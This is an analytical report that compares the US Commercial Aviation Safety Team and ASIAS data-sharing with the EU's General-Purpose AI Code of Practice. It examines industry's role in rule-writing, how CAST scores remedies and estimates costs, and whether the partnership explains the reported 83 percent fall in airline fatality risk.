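# Safety partnerships between industry and regulators: US aviation and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

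## The two arrangements and the terms needed to compare them

Regulators of US civil aviation and of artificial intelligence in the European Union have involved the companies they regulate in deciding what is dangerous and what to do about it. The American arrangement has two main parts. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a voluntary group of government, industry and union members who study accidents and agree on fixes. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme pools confidential safety data from airlines. The European arrangement centres on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Independent experts wrote it, with comments from a thousand or more participants and separate workshops for the AI companies. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

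CAST was formed after a series of fatal US airline accidents. Robert Matthews, a government safety analyst who took part in CAST, reports that US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, in which 841 people died (AeroSafety World, 2007). A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years and urged government and industry to pursue it together. By then the industry had already started, according to *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* by William Bozin, who directed safety at the airlines' trade association. The association, Boeing and a pilots' union founded a team in January 1997, chose to begin without the government, and merged their work with the regulator's the following year. Bozin therefore dates CAST to 1998, though the usual date is 1997.

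The Code began with a statute, which told the European Commission to get such a text written. The main dates on both sides are:

- 1997: government, industry and unions form CAST.
- October 2007: the US regulator and the aviation industry launch ASIAS.
- 30 September 2024 to 10 July 2025: the experts draft the Code, from an opening online meeting with nearly 1,000 participants to publication.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
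- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to investigate those providers, order corrections and fine them.

### Who does what in US aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces minimum standards for making, flying and maintaining aircraft. It also runs US air traffic control, so its own operational mistakes can contribute to an accident. The agency promotes aviation as well. The FAA's *What we do* lists "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics" among its major roles, right after regulating for safety.

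Manufacturers design the aircraft and recommend how to fly and maintain them. Airlines turn those recommendations into their own procedures, train their crews and run FAA-approved maintenance programmes. The pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions hold seats in CAST alongside the employers. The Air Line Pilots Association was the union among the founders of the 1997 industry team. Each member organisation sends senior officials with the authority to commit it to specific actions.

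The unions also matter because much of what the FAA knows about near-accidents comes from voluntary safety reports, which pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and controllers file in return for limits on punishment. An employee who expects to lose a licence over a report has good reason not to file it. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) lists trust between management, labour and the regulator as one of the things that make this kind of information sharing possible.

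The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency set up by Congress. By its own description, it investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, while the FAA writes the rules. A 2007 list in AeroSafety World names some two dozen CAST members and observers, but not the NTSB. This separation is useful to CAST. Its first analysis team worked from the reports of official accident investigators, so airlines, manufacturers and the regulator did not have to begin by agreeing on what had happened in a crash in which one of them might be at fault.

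### Who does what under the AI Act

The duties relevant to the Code fall on providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI are all providers. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

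Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm specific to those models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as examples. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

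The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose sanctions. Like the FAA, it also has a promotional role. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists the uptake of AI and the growth of the European economy as part of the office's work, along with enforcement. The office is small for its job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported a staff of 145, including 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team.

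The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups (the Chairs). Lacourt (2024), in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists expertise, experience and independence among the grounds for choosing them. Civil society organisations, academics, copyright holders and businesses that build on other companies' models commented on the drafts, and member states followed the work through their representatives on the AI Board. Providers could also comment, and they met the Chairs in workshops of their own. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies these workshops by describing providers as the Code's "main addressees". The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants in the whole process.

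Two of the aviation roles have no obvious counterpart in the EU arrangement. Employees of AI companies can report suspected violations to the AI Office in confidence, but they have no organisation with a standing like that of the pilots' unions in CAST. The EU also has no AI equivalent of the NTSB, an independent agency that establishes the cause of every aircraft accident. The AI Office investigates possible breaches of the law, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

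### What Article 56 requires and what a signature gives

The Code's legal basis is Article 56 of the EU AI Act. The Act states providers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice has to turn them into things a company can do. Under Article 56, the code should cover how to keep a model's documentation up to date, how detailed the summary of training content must be, which kinds of systemic risk exist and where they come from, and how a provider should assess, manage and document those risks. It should contain concrete commitments or measures, and participating companies should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results.

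The law's wording describes a more active role in drafting a code for the companies being regulated than for outside groups. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process". The finished code must still aim to take due account of everyone's interests, including those of people affected by AI.

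As a fallback, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to issue its own common rules if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. This gave providers a reason to cooperate, since without a code they might well have faced rules they had not helped to shape. The Code missed its first deadline, 2 May 2025, by about ten weeks, but the Commission and the AI Board then judged it adequate, and the Commission did not use the fallback.

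The legal duties come from the Act and bind every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing adds no new duties, but it gives a provider an easier way to prove that it meets the existing ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories do what the Code sets out. A provider that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that adherence may count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office also undertook to treat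 a signatory that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith.

A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time, and when the text changes the AI Office can only invite companies to sign the new version. By September 2026 the Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed.

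The Code still affects companies that do not sign it. The Commission expects a non-signatory to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures and explaining any gaps. Anyone who influences the Code's text therefore influences the standard for signatories and non-signatories alike. CAST's fixes are voluntary in a similar sense. An airline does not have to adopt them, but the FAA expects it to assess the risks CAST has identified, and an inspector may put it under closer surveillance if it has not.

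### Four activities that go by the name of partnership

US and EU officials describe these arrangements as cooperation or partnership. Those terms cover at least four different activities, and evidence that one of them works is not evidence that the others do.

CAST was founded to analyze accidents jointly. The regulator, companies and unions review past accidents, agree on what went wrong and choose safety enhancements, which are specific fixes that members then commit to carrying out. An accident that has already happened is hard to dismiss, but self-interest can affect the choice of fixes, because the companies that would pay for a fix help decide whether it is worthwhile.

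ASIAS pools safety data to find hazards before they cause crashes. Airlines contribute operational records, including their employees' voluntary safety reports. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airline data in de-identified form, with the names of people and companies removed. In describing the launch, ASIAS's *About* most emphasises a guarantee that sensitive information would be used only to advance safety. A joint leadership body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), now brings ASIAS, CAST and similar teams under one governance structure. The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 also concerns pooled data, and shows that a warning in the data does little good if nobody acts on it.

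A company may also check its own compliance. Since March 2018 every scheduled US airline has had to run a safety management system. The airline looks for hazards in its operation, assesses them and shows the FAA how it plans to deal with them. FAA inspectors then examine whether the system works. The FAA says this adds a layer of protection and does not replace its own oversight. Two aviation cases test this kind of assurance. Southwest Airlines kept flying aircraft that were overdue for inspection after disclosing the lapse to the FAA, and Boeing's own employees did part of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX.

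The Code is a case of writing rules together, in which industry helps set the standard by which the regulator will later judge it. It also leads to self-checking, because a signatory assesses the risks of its own models and reports to the AI Office. The drafting did not involve a common file of accidents or a pool of company data. The signatories have a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, but its stated purpose is the coherent application of the Code.

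Shared hazard analysis combines joint accident analysis and data pooling. The regulator, industry and others use the pooled evidence to find dangers and choose fixes. Aviation's reputation for successful cooperation comes mostly from this work, so CAST's record does not prove that companies should help write their own rules.

### Co-regulation, capture and the need for industry's knowledge

In co-regulation, the law sets a duty and a text written with industry explains how to meet it. Suppose a food law requires every bakery to be hygienic, and the bakers' association and the food inspectorate write a guide on cleaning ovens and storing flour. A baker who follows the guide can cite it when the inspector visits. The Code corresponds to the guide, and the AI Act to the food law.

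Regulation is captured when the regulated industry steers it away from the public interest and towards its own. A town's taxi owners, for example, might persuade the licensing board to stop issuing new licences, so that passengers wait longer and pay more while the owners prosper. A board that made the same decision out of ignorance or for lack of staff would be a bad regulator, but it would not be captured, because the industry did not bring the decision about. Co-regulation need not involve capture. Bakers who help write food safety rules may know of a source of contamination that no inspector has thought of. They may also use that role to remove expensive requirements, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which they were doing.

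Regulators run this risk because they cannot see most of what they regulate. According to the FAA, an airline crew landed by mistake on a taxiway in 2017 at an airport with no control tower. The pilots reported the mistake themselves and talked freely to investigators, who learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights and left only the taxiway lights on. The next crew could have made the same mistake, and an inspector reviewing the airline's paperwork would have had little chance of discovering the fault. Providers of AI models similarly know more than the AI Office about how they trained and tested a model and what went wrong along the way.

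To keep safety reports coming, the FAA answers honest mistakes with training and better procedures, and reserves legal enforcement for reckless conduct, flagrant violations and refusals to cooperate. This is probably a sensible policy, but it makes the FAA dependent on the reports. If it punishes too readily, the reports may stop, and if it worries too much about losing them, it may not punish when it should. Confidentiality can also keep the data airlines share from reaching the people who enforce the rules. In 2013, the US Transportation Department's Inspector General found in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* that the FAA's own inspectors still had only limited access to ASIAS.

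Companies that help write rules bring both knowledge and self-interest, and who sees the text first can matter as much as who writes it. The IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that a group of members of the European Parliament complained after the Chairs delivered the final Code. They objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes.

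## How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team turned accidents into agreed fixes

Two crashes in 1996 turned a bad run of accidents into a political problem. In May a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard, and in July a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230. In August the White House set up its commission on aviation safety, the source of the 80 percent goal, under Vice President Al Gore. Congress soon formed a second commission under Norman Mineta, who later became transportation secretary. According to *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the second commission reported in December 1997 and recommended that the FAA and industry write a joint plan to carry out many existing safety recommendations. According to slides that CAST presented around 2008, the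 commission also demanded that the plan's priorities come from objective, quantitative analysis of safety data.

Robert Matthews writes in AeroSafety World that deciding exactly how to work together was harder than agreeing to do so. CAST is distinctive mainly for how it handled this, with a set of rules for its members and a procedure for turning accident reports into a short list of projects.

### Members and rules

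The FAA, NASA and the industry's own safety team started CAST, then decided that it could not work without the Department of Defense and the unions. The membership has changed little since. SKYbrary lists the FAA, NASA, the Department of Defense and Transport Canada as the government members. Two pilots' organisations and the air traffic controllers' union represent employees. The industry members include Boeing, Airbus, General Electric on behalf of all engine makers, an airports' association and three airline trade associations. CAST's slides list the NTSB as an observer. The membership includes no passengers' organisation, so the FAA and the other public agencies have to represent passengers, who bear most of the risk.

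CAST has one co-chair from government and one from industry. Its members decide by consensus and expect every member to support the decisions. Representatives can raise any issue without fear of being quoted, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without its owner's permission.

Other countries have copied these rules. RASG-PA's *Guidance Material for Implementing a Collaborative Safety Team (CST)* (2023), written for a regional group under the UN's aviation agency, names CAST as the earliest of several such teams in the Americas and draws lessons from their experience. It advises governments to keep a team's work separate from inspection and enforcement, and to promise that the regulator will not punish anyone based on what it learns there. It even suggests that a team could operate without the regulator where national law would otherwise prevent companies from sharing information. CAST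 never did this, and it would have been much less effective without the FAA, which has to carry out many of the fixes itself.

### Taking accidents apart

CAST divides the work among three kinds of team. A joint safety analysis team studies one type of accident and proposes remedies. A joint safety implementation team works out which remedies are feasible and turns them into projects. A measurement team estimates how much risk the projects remove and what they cost. The analysis and implementation teams disband when they finish, while the measurement team is permanent.

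CAST started with a common list of the fatal accidents and non-fatal "hull losses", in which the aircraft was beyond repair, that US airlines had suffered from 1987 to 1996. It assigned each accident to a single type. CAST also counted about 7,500 deaths worldwide from airline accidents, hijackings and sabotage in those ten years. Almost a third of them, 2,396, were in controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground without realising it. Loss of control in flight killed another 2,221 people. CAST worked first on these two types and on accidents during approach and landing.

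The first analysis team began studying controlled flight into terrain in autumn 1997. It worked from ten well-documented reports by accident investigators in several countries. For each crash, the team wrote out the chain of events in detail, marked what someone had done wrong or failed to do at each point, and listed remedies for each problem. Some of these problems were not in the official report. The team then rated how effective each remedy would be against this type of accident.

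In 2010 CAST assigned a team to study crews who lose track of what their aircraft is doing. *Airplane State Awareness* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes how the team's co-chair, Michael Snow of Boeing, analyzed the loss of Kenya Airways Flight 507. The Boeing 737 took off from Douala in Cameroon on a dark, stormy night in May 2007. At about 1,000 feet the autopilot was off, and the team inferred from the cockpit recording that the crew did not know it. Over roughly 30 seconds the aircraft's bank grew from 20 to 35 degrees, too slowly for the pilots to feel. A warning system then called out "bank angle". The pilot turned the control wheel right, left and right again, mostly right, and the aircraft rolled past the vertical and crashed.

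CAST's method breaks the accident into separate problems, each with its own possible remedy, where an accident report might put most of it down to pilot error. The crew had misunderstood the autopilot, which better training and procedures could address. The warning indicated that the bank was too steep but not which way to roll, so the alert itself could be redesigned. Newer systems call out "roll right" or "roll left" and show a red arrow in that direction, and CAST later adopted this kind of guidance as a safety enhancement for new aircraft designs.

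The team analysed 18 accidents and incidents in this way. Each involved at least six of the team's recurring themes, which included fatigue, poor training and confusion about automation. Ineffective alerts and a badly managed distraction appeared in all 18. The team had picked the events as the best examples of lost awareness, so these proportions do not describe accidents in general. The findings still suggest why several modest fixes may prevent a crash that has no single cause, since each fix interrupts the sequence of events at a different point.

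A team can compare accidents only if it uses the same words for the same problem. The JHSAT is a US helicopter safety team whose method evolved from Boeing's and CAST's. Under its process guide, analysts match each problem to a standard statement from a common list. By about 2008, CAST's own teams had written more than 450 problem statements and proposed over 900 remedies.

### From hundreds of remedies to a few projects

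The 900 remedies were too many to carry out, and many overlapped. The terrain team proposed 106, the approach and landing team 192, and the loss-of-control team 292. CAST scores the remedies to narrow them down.

The effectiveness score comes from the analysis team. It combines a remedy's power against the problem, the team's confidence that it would work in practice, and its applicability to future flights. The implementation team then rates feasibility on six counts:

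- technical: whether the remedy can be put into effect at all
- financial: whether anyone can pay for it
- operational: whether it fits into the aviation system and would produce results there
- schedule: whether the members can finish it in the stated time
- regulatory: whether they can do it without a lengthy rulemaking process
- social: whether the public would accept it

CAST's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) sets out how the team that followed up Snow's analysis used these ratings. It averaged them into one feasibility score and multiplied that by the effectiveness score:

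overall score = effectiveness × feasibility

Remedies that scored above 4.7 went forward. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a new simulator exercise has an effectiveness of 2.5, and the team rates its feasibility from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) on the six counts as 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3. Multiplying the effectiveness by the average feasibility, 2.5, gives an overall score of 6.25, so the exercise goes forward. Redesigning the controls in existing aircraft would be more effective, at 3, but it is expensive and slow and needs new regulations. Its feasibility ratings of 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 average 1.5, which gives an overall score of 4.5, so the team drops it.

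The procedure is meant to work this way, which is sensible up to a point, because a remedy that nobody can carry out saves no lives. But it favors fixes that airlines can adopt cheaply and voluntarily, even before any member has objected. A remedy loses points if it is hard to finance, and also if it would require the FAA to write a rule.

The team also used judgment in setting the threshold at 4.7, partly because the scores had a natural gap there. It wanted to keep a reasonable balance of design, training and operational remedies, and about the same share of remedies as earlier teams had kept. Eighty-one remedies passed. The team grouped them into 11 safety enhancements and wrote a detailed plan for each, stating who would do what, by when and at what estimated cost. It could still include a remedy that scored below the threshold if that remedy strengthened an enhancement without adding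 to its cost.

### Estimating the risk removed and the cost

The measurement team scores each accident in CAST's data by severity. It then estimates how much each safety enhancement would have reduced the risk of each accident, and adds up the results for the whole plan. The team updates the estimate as members carry out the work.

CAST's work on aircraft that run off the runway has unusually clear arithmetic. In CAST's *Runway Excursion Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2015), a combined team predicted that without further action US airlines would have 1.1 fatal accidents of this kind between 2014 and 2025, and 9.7 non-fatal ones that destroyed the aircraft. An average flight would have 108 people aboard, and past accidents suggested that 29 percent of them would die in a fatal one, or about 31 people. The Department of Transportation valued a life saved at $9.1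 million, which comes to $285 million. With $25 million for the lost aircraft, the investigation and the clean-up, a fatal accident would cost $310 million. The total is:

1.1 × $310 million + 9.7 × $25 million = $584 million

Cutting the risk by one percent is therefore worth about $5.8 million. One enhancement asks crews to check before landing whether the runway is long enough, using up-to-date reports of how slippery it is and adding a 15 percent margin. The team expected this check to cut the risk by 15 percent, a benefit of roughly $88 million. It found that each of the five enhancements it could compare this way would return at least seven times its cost.

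Two of the inputs deserve some suspicion. The estimate of 15 percent assumes that the enhancement would reach 93 percent of US airline flights by 2018. The team took the 93 percent from the share of flights operated by airlines that belong to one of CAST's three airline trade associations, so it assumed that all of these airlines would do what CAST had agreed.

The cost estimates come from the companies that would have to pay for the fixes. The team on lost awareness used the highest figures that the parties supplied, and called its estimates conservative for that reason. Using high figures strengthens the case for the enhancements that passed. But it could also keep an expensive, borderline fix from passing, and a company that dislikes the fix has a reason to quote a high price.

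The measurement team estimated in 2007 that the plan's enhancements had together removed 73 percent of the risk, at a cost to government and industry of $540 million over 13 years. It also estimated that accidents cost the equivalent of $90 per US airline flight, or about $1.05 billion a year, and that the full plan would cut this to $32 per flight. That would save more than $670 million a year, which is more than the entire 13-year cost. These figures are CAST's projections of what its own fixes achieve, whereas the 83 percent fall in fatality risk that officials usually quote is based on the accident record.

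In October 2007 the plan had 65 projects, 47 near-term and 18 long-term. Members had completed 40 and were working on the other 25. A year or so later the plan had 70 projects, 47 of them complete. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* now lists 127. The plan began with past accidents and now also covers hazards identified from pooled flight data.

### Terrain warnings, from the accident reports to the cockpit

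Controlled flight into terrain was a good first subject because these accidents happen to working aircraft whose crews don't know where the ground is. Older warning devices measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. A terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position and the flight path ahead with a stored terrain map, which gives the pilots more time to climb.

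Several organisations had studied the problem before CAST, including the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, and the terrain team checked its findings against their work before reporting in November 1998. The Dutch work was probably Khatwa and Roelen (1997), which examined 156 fatal accidents of this type from 1988 to 1994 and considered factors including the crew, the weather, the airline and the equipment on board. CAST's contribution was to get the people who would have to act to agree on what to do. The implementation team reduced the 106 remedies to eight projects.

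The completed enhancements in CAST's slides include terrain warning systems, crew training, standard operating procedures, precision approaches that guide a descending aircraft along a safe path, and a system that alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low. The FAA was responsible for some of this work because it runs air traffic control.

Installing the cockpit equipment was voluntary at first, but in March 2000 the FAA issued a rule that required terrain warning systems in turbine-powered airliners. Aircraft built after 29 March 2002 had to have one from the start, and airlines had until 29 March 2005 to fit the rest. The terrain warnings that CAST counted as complete were therefore a fix the FAA had made compulsory, though the agreed changes in procedures and training that went with them did not depend on this rule.

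The equipment later helped to find new problems. Fee (2014), in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) Initiatives to Improve Runway Safety*, described a cluster of terrain alerts near Mount Diablo, east of Oakland, California. A team redesigning the local airspace proposed a new route and recommended shifting it during the design work to minimize the alerts. Nobody had crashed in this case, and the remedy was to change the route rather than give pilots another instruction.

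Accidents of this type have become much rarer. Rosenkrans wrote in 2015 that technology and training had been credited with halving them worldwide over twenty years. CAST's figure for 1987 to 1996 is 2,396 deaths. For 2008 to 2017, the Flight Safety Foundation cites an airline industry count of 892 deaths in 42 fatal accidents. The two counts may not cover quite the same aircraft, but the difference is large. It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to CAST, because the voluntary training, the new technology and the FAA's rule all arrived within a few years of each other.

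The success of terrain warnings may also make the method look more effective than it is. Snow said that loss of control has more varied causes than flight into terrain, so it is less suited to a single alerting system. He saw only a little progress in preventing it, and said that some of the technology his team had selected might not be in wide use until 2035.

### What holds members to a voluntary promise

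Fee compared voluntary and mandatory measures. A mandatory measure is enforceable, and everyone eventually carries it out, but it takes longer, can provoke opposition and is hard to adapt to different aircraft and airlines. A voluntary measure is quicker and more flexible, and usually has a consensus behind it, but nobody can enforce it or guarantee that every airline will adopt it.

CAST relies on several pressures instead of enforcement. The officials who agree to a project can commit their organisations, so they cannot easily say afterwards that head office refused. The written plan names the organisations responsible for each action and gives a deadline, and the other members can see whether they have met it. Airlines that ignore the risks CAST has identified also have to answer to FAA inspectors. Some members seem to take pride in the arrangement. In NASA's *Aviation Safety Takes Center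 Stage*, George Finelli, a former head of its aviation safety programme, says the team was unique because airlines, pilots and manufacturers "were volunteering to change what they did" without a mandate.

Matthews adds that safety is good for business. CAST's figures support this for the industry as a whole, but less so for a single airline. If all US airlines together can expect about one fatal runway accident in eleven years, any one airline that skips the fix will most likely never have that accident. It is certain to save the cost of the fix and takes on a small extra risk, part of which falls on its passengers. Self-interest alone will therefore not persuade every airline to adopt the fix, and the last few to act may be the ones that most need it.

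CAST relies on airlines' own reports when it marks work as complete. One action in the landing-distance enhancement required airlines to build the new runway data into their crews' planning. In *SE 215*, CAST states that it closed this action "based on air carriers reporting" that they had done so, and encourages the remaining airlines to follow. CAST therefore stops tracking an enhancement and calls it complete when enough members have reported progress, though some airlines may still not have adopted it.

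### Whether consensus lets a member block a costly fix

If every member has to agree, any one of them can block a proposal. An airline association that doesn't want to pay for new equipment can withhold its consent, and the others must then drop the proposal or weaken it until the association accepts. CAST keeps its members' opinions confidential, so outsiders can't count how often this has happened.

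The public reports show a pattern that fits the objection. Among the enhancements meant to stop aircraft from running off the runway, a cockpit system that warns pilots when they are about to run out of runway had the largest estimated benefit. It would have cut the risk by 23.3 percent if every US airliner had been fitted with it by 2025. CAST asked manufacturers to keep developing these systems, but asked airlines only to study whether installing them was feasible. The portfolio's total cost of about $20 million excludes installing the systems throughout the fleet. By contrast, CAST recommended adopting the cheaper training and procedures outright, and assumed that 93 percent of flights would benefit.

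The team studying lost awareness reached a similar result. It agreed on safety enhancements for new aircraft designs, but for most of the same features in existing aircraft, it recommended that manufacturers first assess feasibility model by model. Airliners stay in service for decades, so this delays much of the benefit.

None of this proves that anyone used a veto. The runway team explained its caution by saying that fitting the system to an aircraft close to retirement would probably not be worth the money, and it wrote a method for airlines to work this out for their own fleets. An impartial cost-benefit analysis might well have reached the same answer. Airbus, Boeing and Honeywell also took part in the runway team, and all three had warning systems of this kind to sell. CAST therefore includes manufacturers with a reason to argue for expensive equipment as well as airlines with a reason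 to argue against it.

The better answer to the objection is that a veto in CAST stops only a voluntary agreement. The FAA can still make rules, as it did for terrain warnings. RASG-PA likewise expects a team led jointly by industry and the regulator to produce regulatory initiatives as well as voluntary ones. Rulemaking is a safeguard only if the FAA is willing to act without consensus when a fix is worth having, which may be awkward after years of building trust with the companies concerned.

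CAST continued to rely on persuasion for the runway warnings. The airlines were to draw up plans by June 2017 to fit the technology to existing aircraft where feasible. According to its *SE 218*, CAST closed that action based on a survey by the airlines' own trade associations, and it "encourages" any airline still without a plan to make one.

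## Whether the partnership caused the 83 percent fall in fatality risk

CAST's reliance on persuasion would be easier to defend if the partnership had made flying much safer. Officials usually cite an 83 percent fall in fatality risk on US airlines and compare it with the original goal of an 80 percent cut in ten years. The target and the result measure different things, and official accounts give different dates, so the comparison doesn't show that CAST beat its target.

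The goal was set for the fatal accident rate, whereas the 83 percent figure is a fall in fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people aboard who died. According to GAO (2000), the audit agency of the US Congress, the FAA aimed for 80 percent fewer fatal accidents per million flight hours by 2007. Duke (2003), in *Safer Skies*, gives the goal as 80 percent below the 1994–96 rate per 100,000 departures. *CAST Safety Enhancements*, an online reference page, says CAST could report the 83 percent fall by 2007, while the FAA dates the fall from 1998 to 2008.

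Estimates made in 2007 were lower than 83 percent. CAST estimated 73 percent, which Matthews conceded in AeroSafety World fell short of the goal. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) put the fall in fatal crashes over the decade at 65 percent.

The FAA has also been inconsistent about the cause. In 2018 it credited CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". In *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016), it used almost the same words in one passage but wrote in another that CAST had cut the risk by 83 percent through cooperation and trust. In the second passage, the FAA cited the figure to support an enforcement policy it had adopted in 2015, seven years after the fall ended.

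### Accident rate and fatality risk

The fatal accident rate counts every fatal accident once, whether it kills one person or everyone aboard. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a set of CAST slides on the website of the UN's aviation agency, defines fatality risk differently:

fatality risk = sum of the shares of people aboard who died in each accident ÷ number of flights

Suppose airlines make 10 million flights and have four fatal accidents. Two kill everyone aboard and two kill half. The fatal accident rate is 4 ÷ 10 million, or 0.4 per million flights. The fatality risk is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 10 million, or 0.3 per million flights. The next 10 million flights also have four fatal accidents, but each kills 1 percent of the people aboard. The rate is still 0.4 per million, while the risk has fallen by almost 99 percent, to 0.004 per million.

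Fatality risk is the better guide to a traveller's chance of dying, so CAST had a good reason to adopt it. But the measure oddly gives a cargo crash that kills both pilots the same weight as a crash that kills everyone on a full airliner.

How much safety appears to have improved depends heavily on the measure. From 1987 to 2000, US airlines had 77 accidents that killed someone aboard or destroyed the aircraft, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) scored these as equal to 43.9 full planeloads of deaths. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents and 13.9 planeloads for those years. Accidents per year therefore fell by about half, and planeloads per year by 81 percent. Planeloads fell more because the accidents that still happened killed a much smaller share of the people aboard.

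### How much of the fall could be chance

Fatal airline accidents are so rare that luck has a large effect on the figures for any short period. If the underlying risk implies an average of 1.5 fatal accidents in a period, and accidents happen independently, the chance of having none is e^−1.5, or 22 percent. The chance of three or more is 19 percent. Either result could therefore occur without any change in safety.

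The worst year for jet airliners worldwide was 1983, with 2.41 aircraft destroyed per million departures, and the best was 1984, with 0.67 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). No safety programme could have produced that 72 percent fall in one year.

The same problem affects the FAA's dates. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, 1 person died in US airline accidents in 1998 and 3 died in 2008. The 83 percent can't be a comparison of those two years. It probably compares averages over several years, since CAST's slides plot five-year averages. Averages also depend heavily on the years chosen, as the same figures show:

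| Years | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | 31 |
| 1994–1996 | 262 |
| 1997–1999 | 7 |
| 2000–2003 | 161 (about 95 without the 11 September hijackings) |
| 2004–2008 | 18 |

The White House commission set its goal just after the worst years in the table. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counts 12 fatal accidents in 1994–1996, compared with 14 in 1990–1992, but the later ones killed more than six times as many people. Deaths would probably have fallen after that even if nobody had done anything. Average deaths in 2004–2008 were only about 40 percent lower than in 1990–1993, though airlines were also flying more. CAST's own baseline of 1987 to 1996 is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes years with fewer deaths.

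But chance cannot explain the whole improvement. The Flight Safety Foundation reports an NTSB comparison of two much longer periods, in which US airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017. They also flew more in the second period, 310 million hours against 225 million, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. The fatal accident rate fell 80 percent, from 0.030 to 0.006 per 100,000 flight hours. At the old rate, the second period would have had about 93 fatal accidents. The rate did eventually fall by about as much as the White House commission had asked, but the NTSB's figures do not show that it fell that far by 2007 or that CAST was the reason.

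### What CAST and ASIAS could have affected by 2008

The timing limits how much of the fall CAST could have caused. Its first analysis team reported only in late 1998 and its loss-of-control team in 2000, and airlines had until 2005 to fit terrain warning systems. CAST cannot have contributed much to the very low death toll of 1997 to 1999. That toll was lower than the toll in 2004 to 2008, when many of CAST's fixes were in place.

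ASIAS can explain almost none of the fall, because it began in October 2007. The FAA wrote in 2018 that CAST had based its latest 22 safety enhancements on ASIAS data, but these came too late to contribute to the fall. The 83 percent figure is therefore at most evidence for the joint study of past accidents, not for pooling confidential data.

### Newer aircraft, compulsory equipment and better training

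Flying was getting safer long before CAST. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* shows a steady fall in the worldwide fatal accident rate since 1959 and credits the technology in each new generation of aircraft, an explanation in which Airbus has a commercial interest. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), a review that Congress requested, cites industry statistics that US commercial aviation has become more than 40 times safer over several decades.

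This long-run trend gives a rough idea of what might have happened without CAST. A 40-fold improvement spread evenly over sixty years is a fall of about 46 percent per decade, and over forty years it is about 60 percent per decade. The real decline was uneven, so these figures are only rough comparisons, but more than half of the 83 percent fall might have happened in an ordinary decade.

Compulsory equipment had already produced one large improvement. The FAA says US passenger airlines averaged two fatal crashes a year from controlled flight into terrain until the mid-1970s. In December 1974 a Boeing 727 hit a hill near Washington's Dulles airport, with no system to warn the crew that they were too low. In 1975, more than twenty years before CAST, the FAA required ground proximity warnings on commercial aircraft with more than 30 seats.

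The newer terrain warning systems were even more effective. According to AeroSafety World (2008), no aircraft with a working system had ever flown into terrain under its crew's control, and only 5 percent of the world's commercial jets still lacked one. This is strong evidence that the equipment works, but weaker evidence for the partnership, because the FAA's rule could also explain the lives saved.

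Better engines probably explain very little of the fall directly. In CAST's slides, accidents classed as engine failures account for about 1 percent of fatality risk from 1987 to 2000. The true share may be higher, because an engine failure can also start an accident that CAST classes as loss of control, but most of the risk came from other causes.

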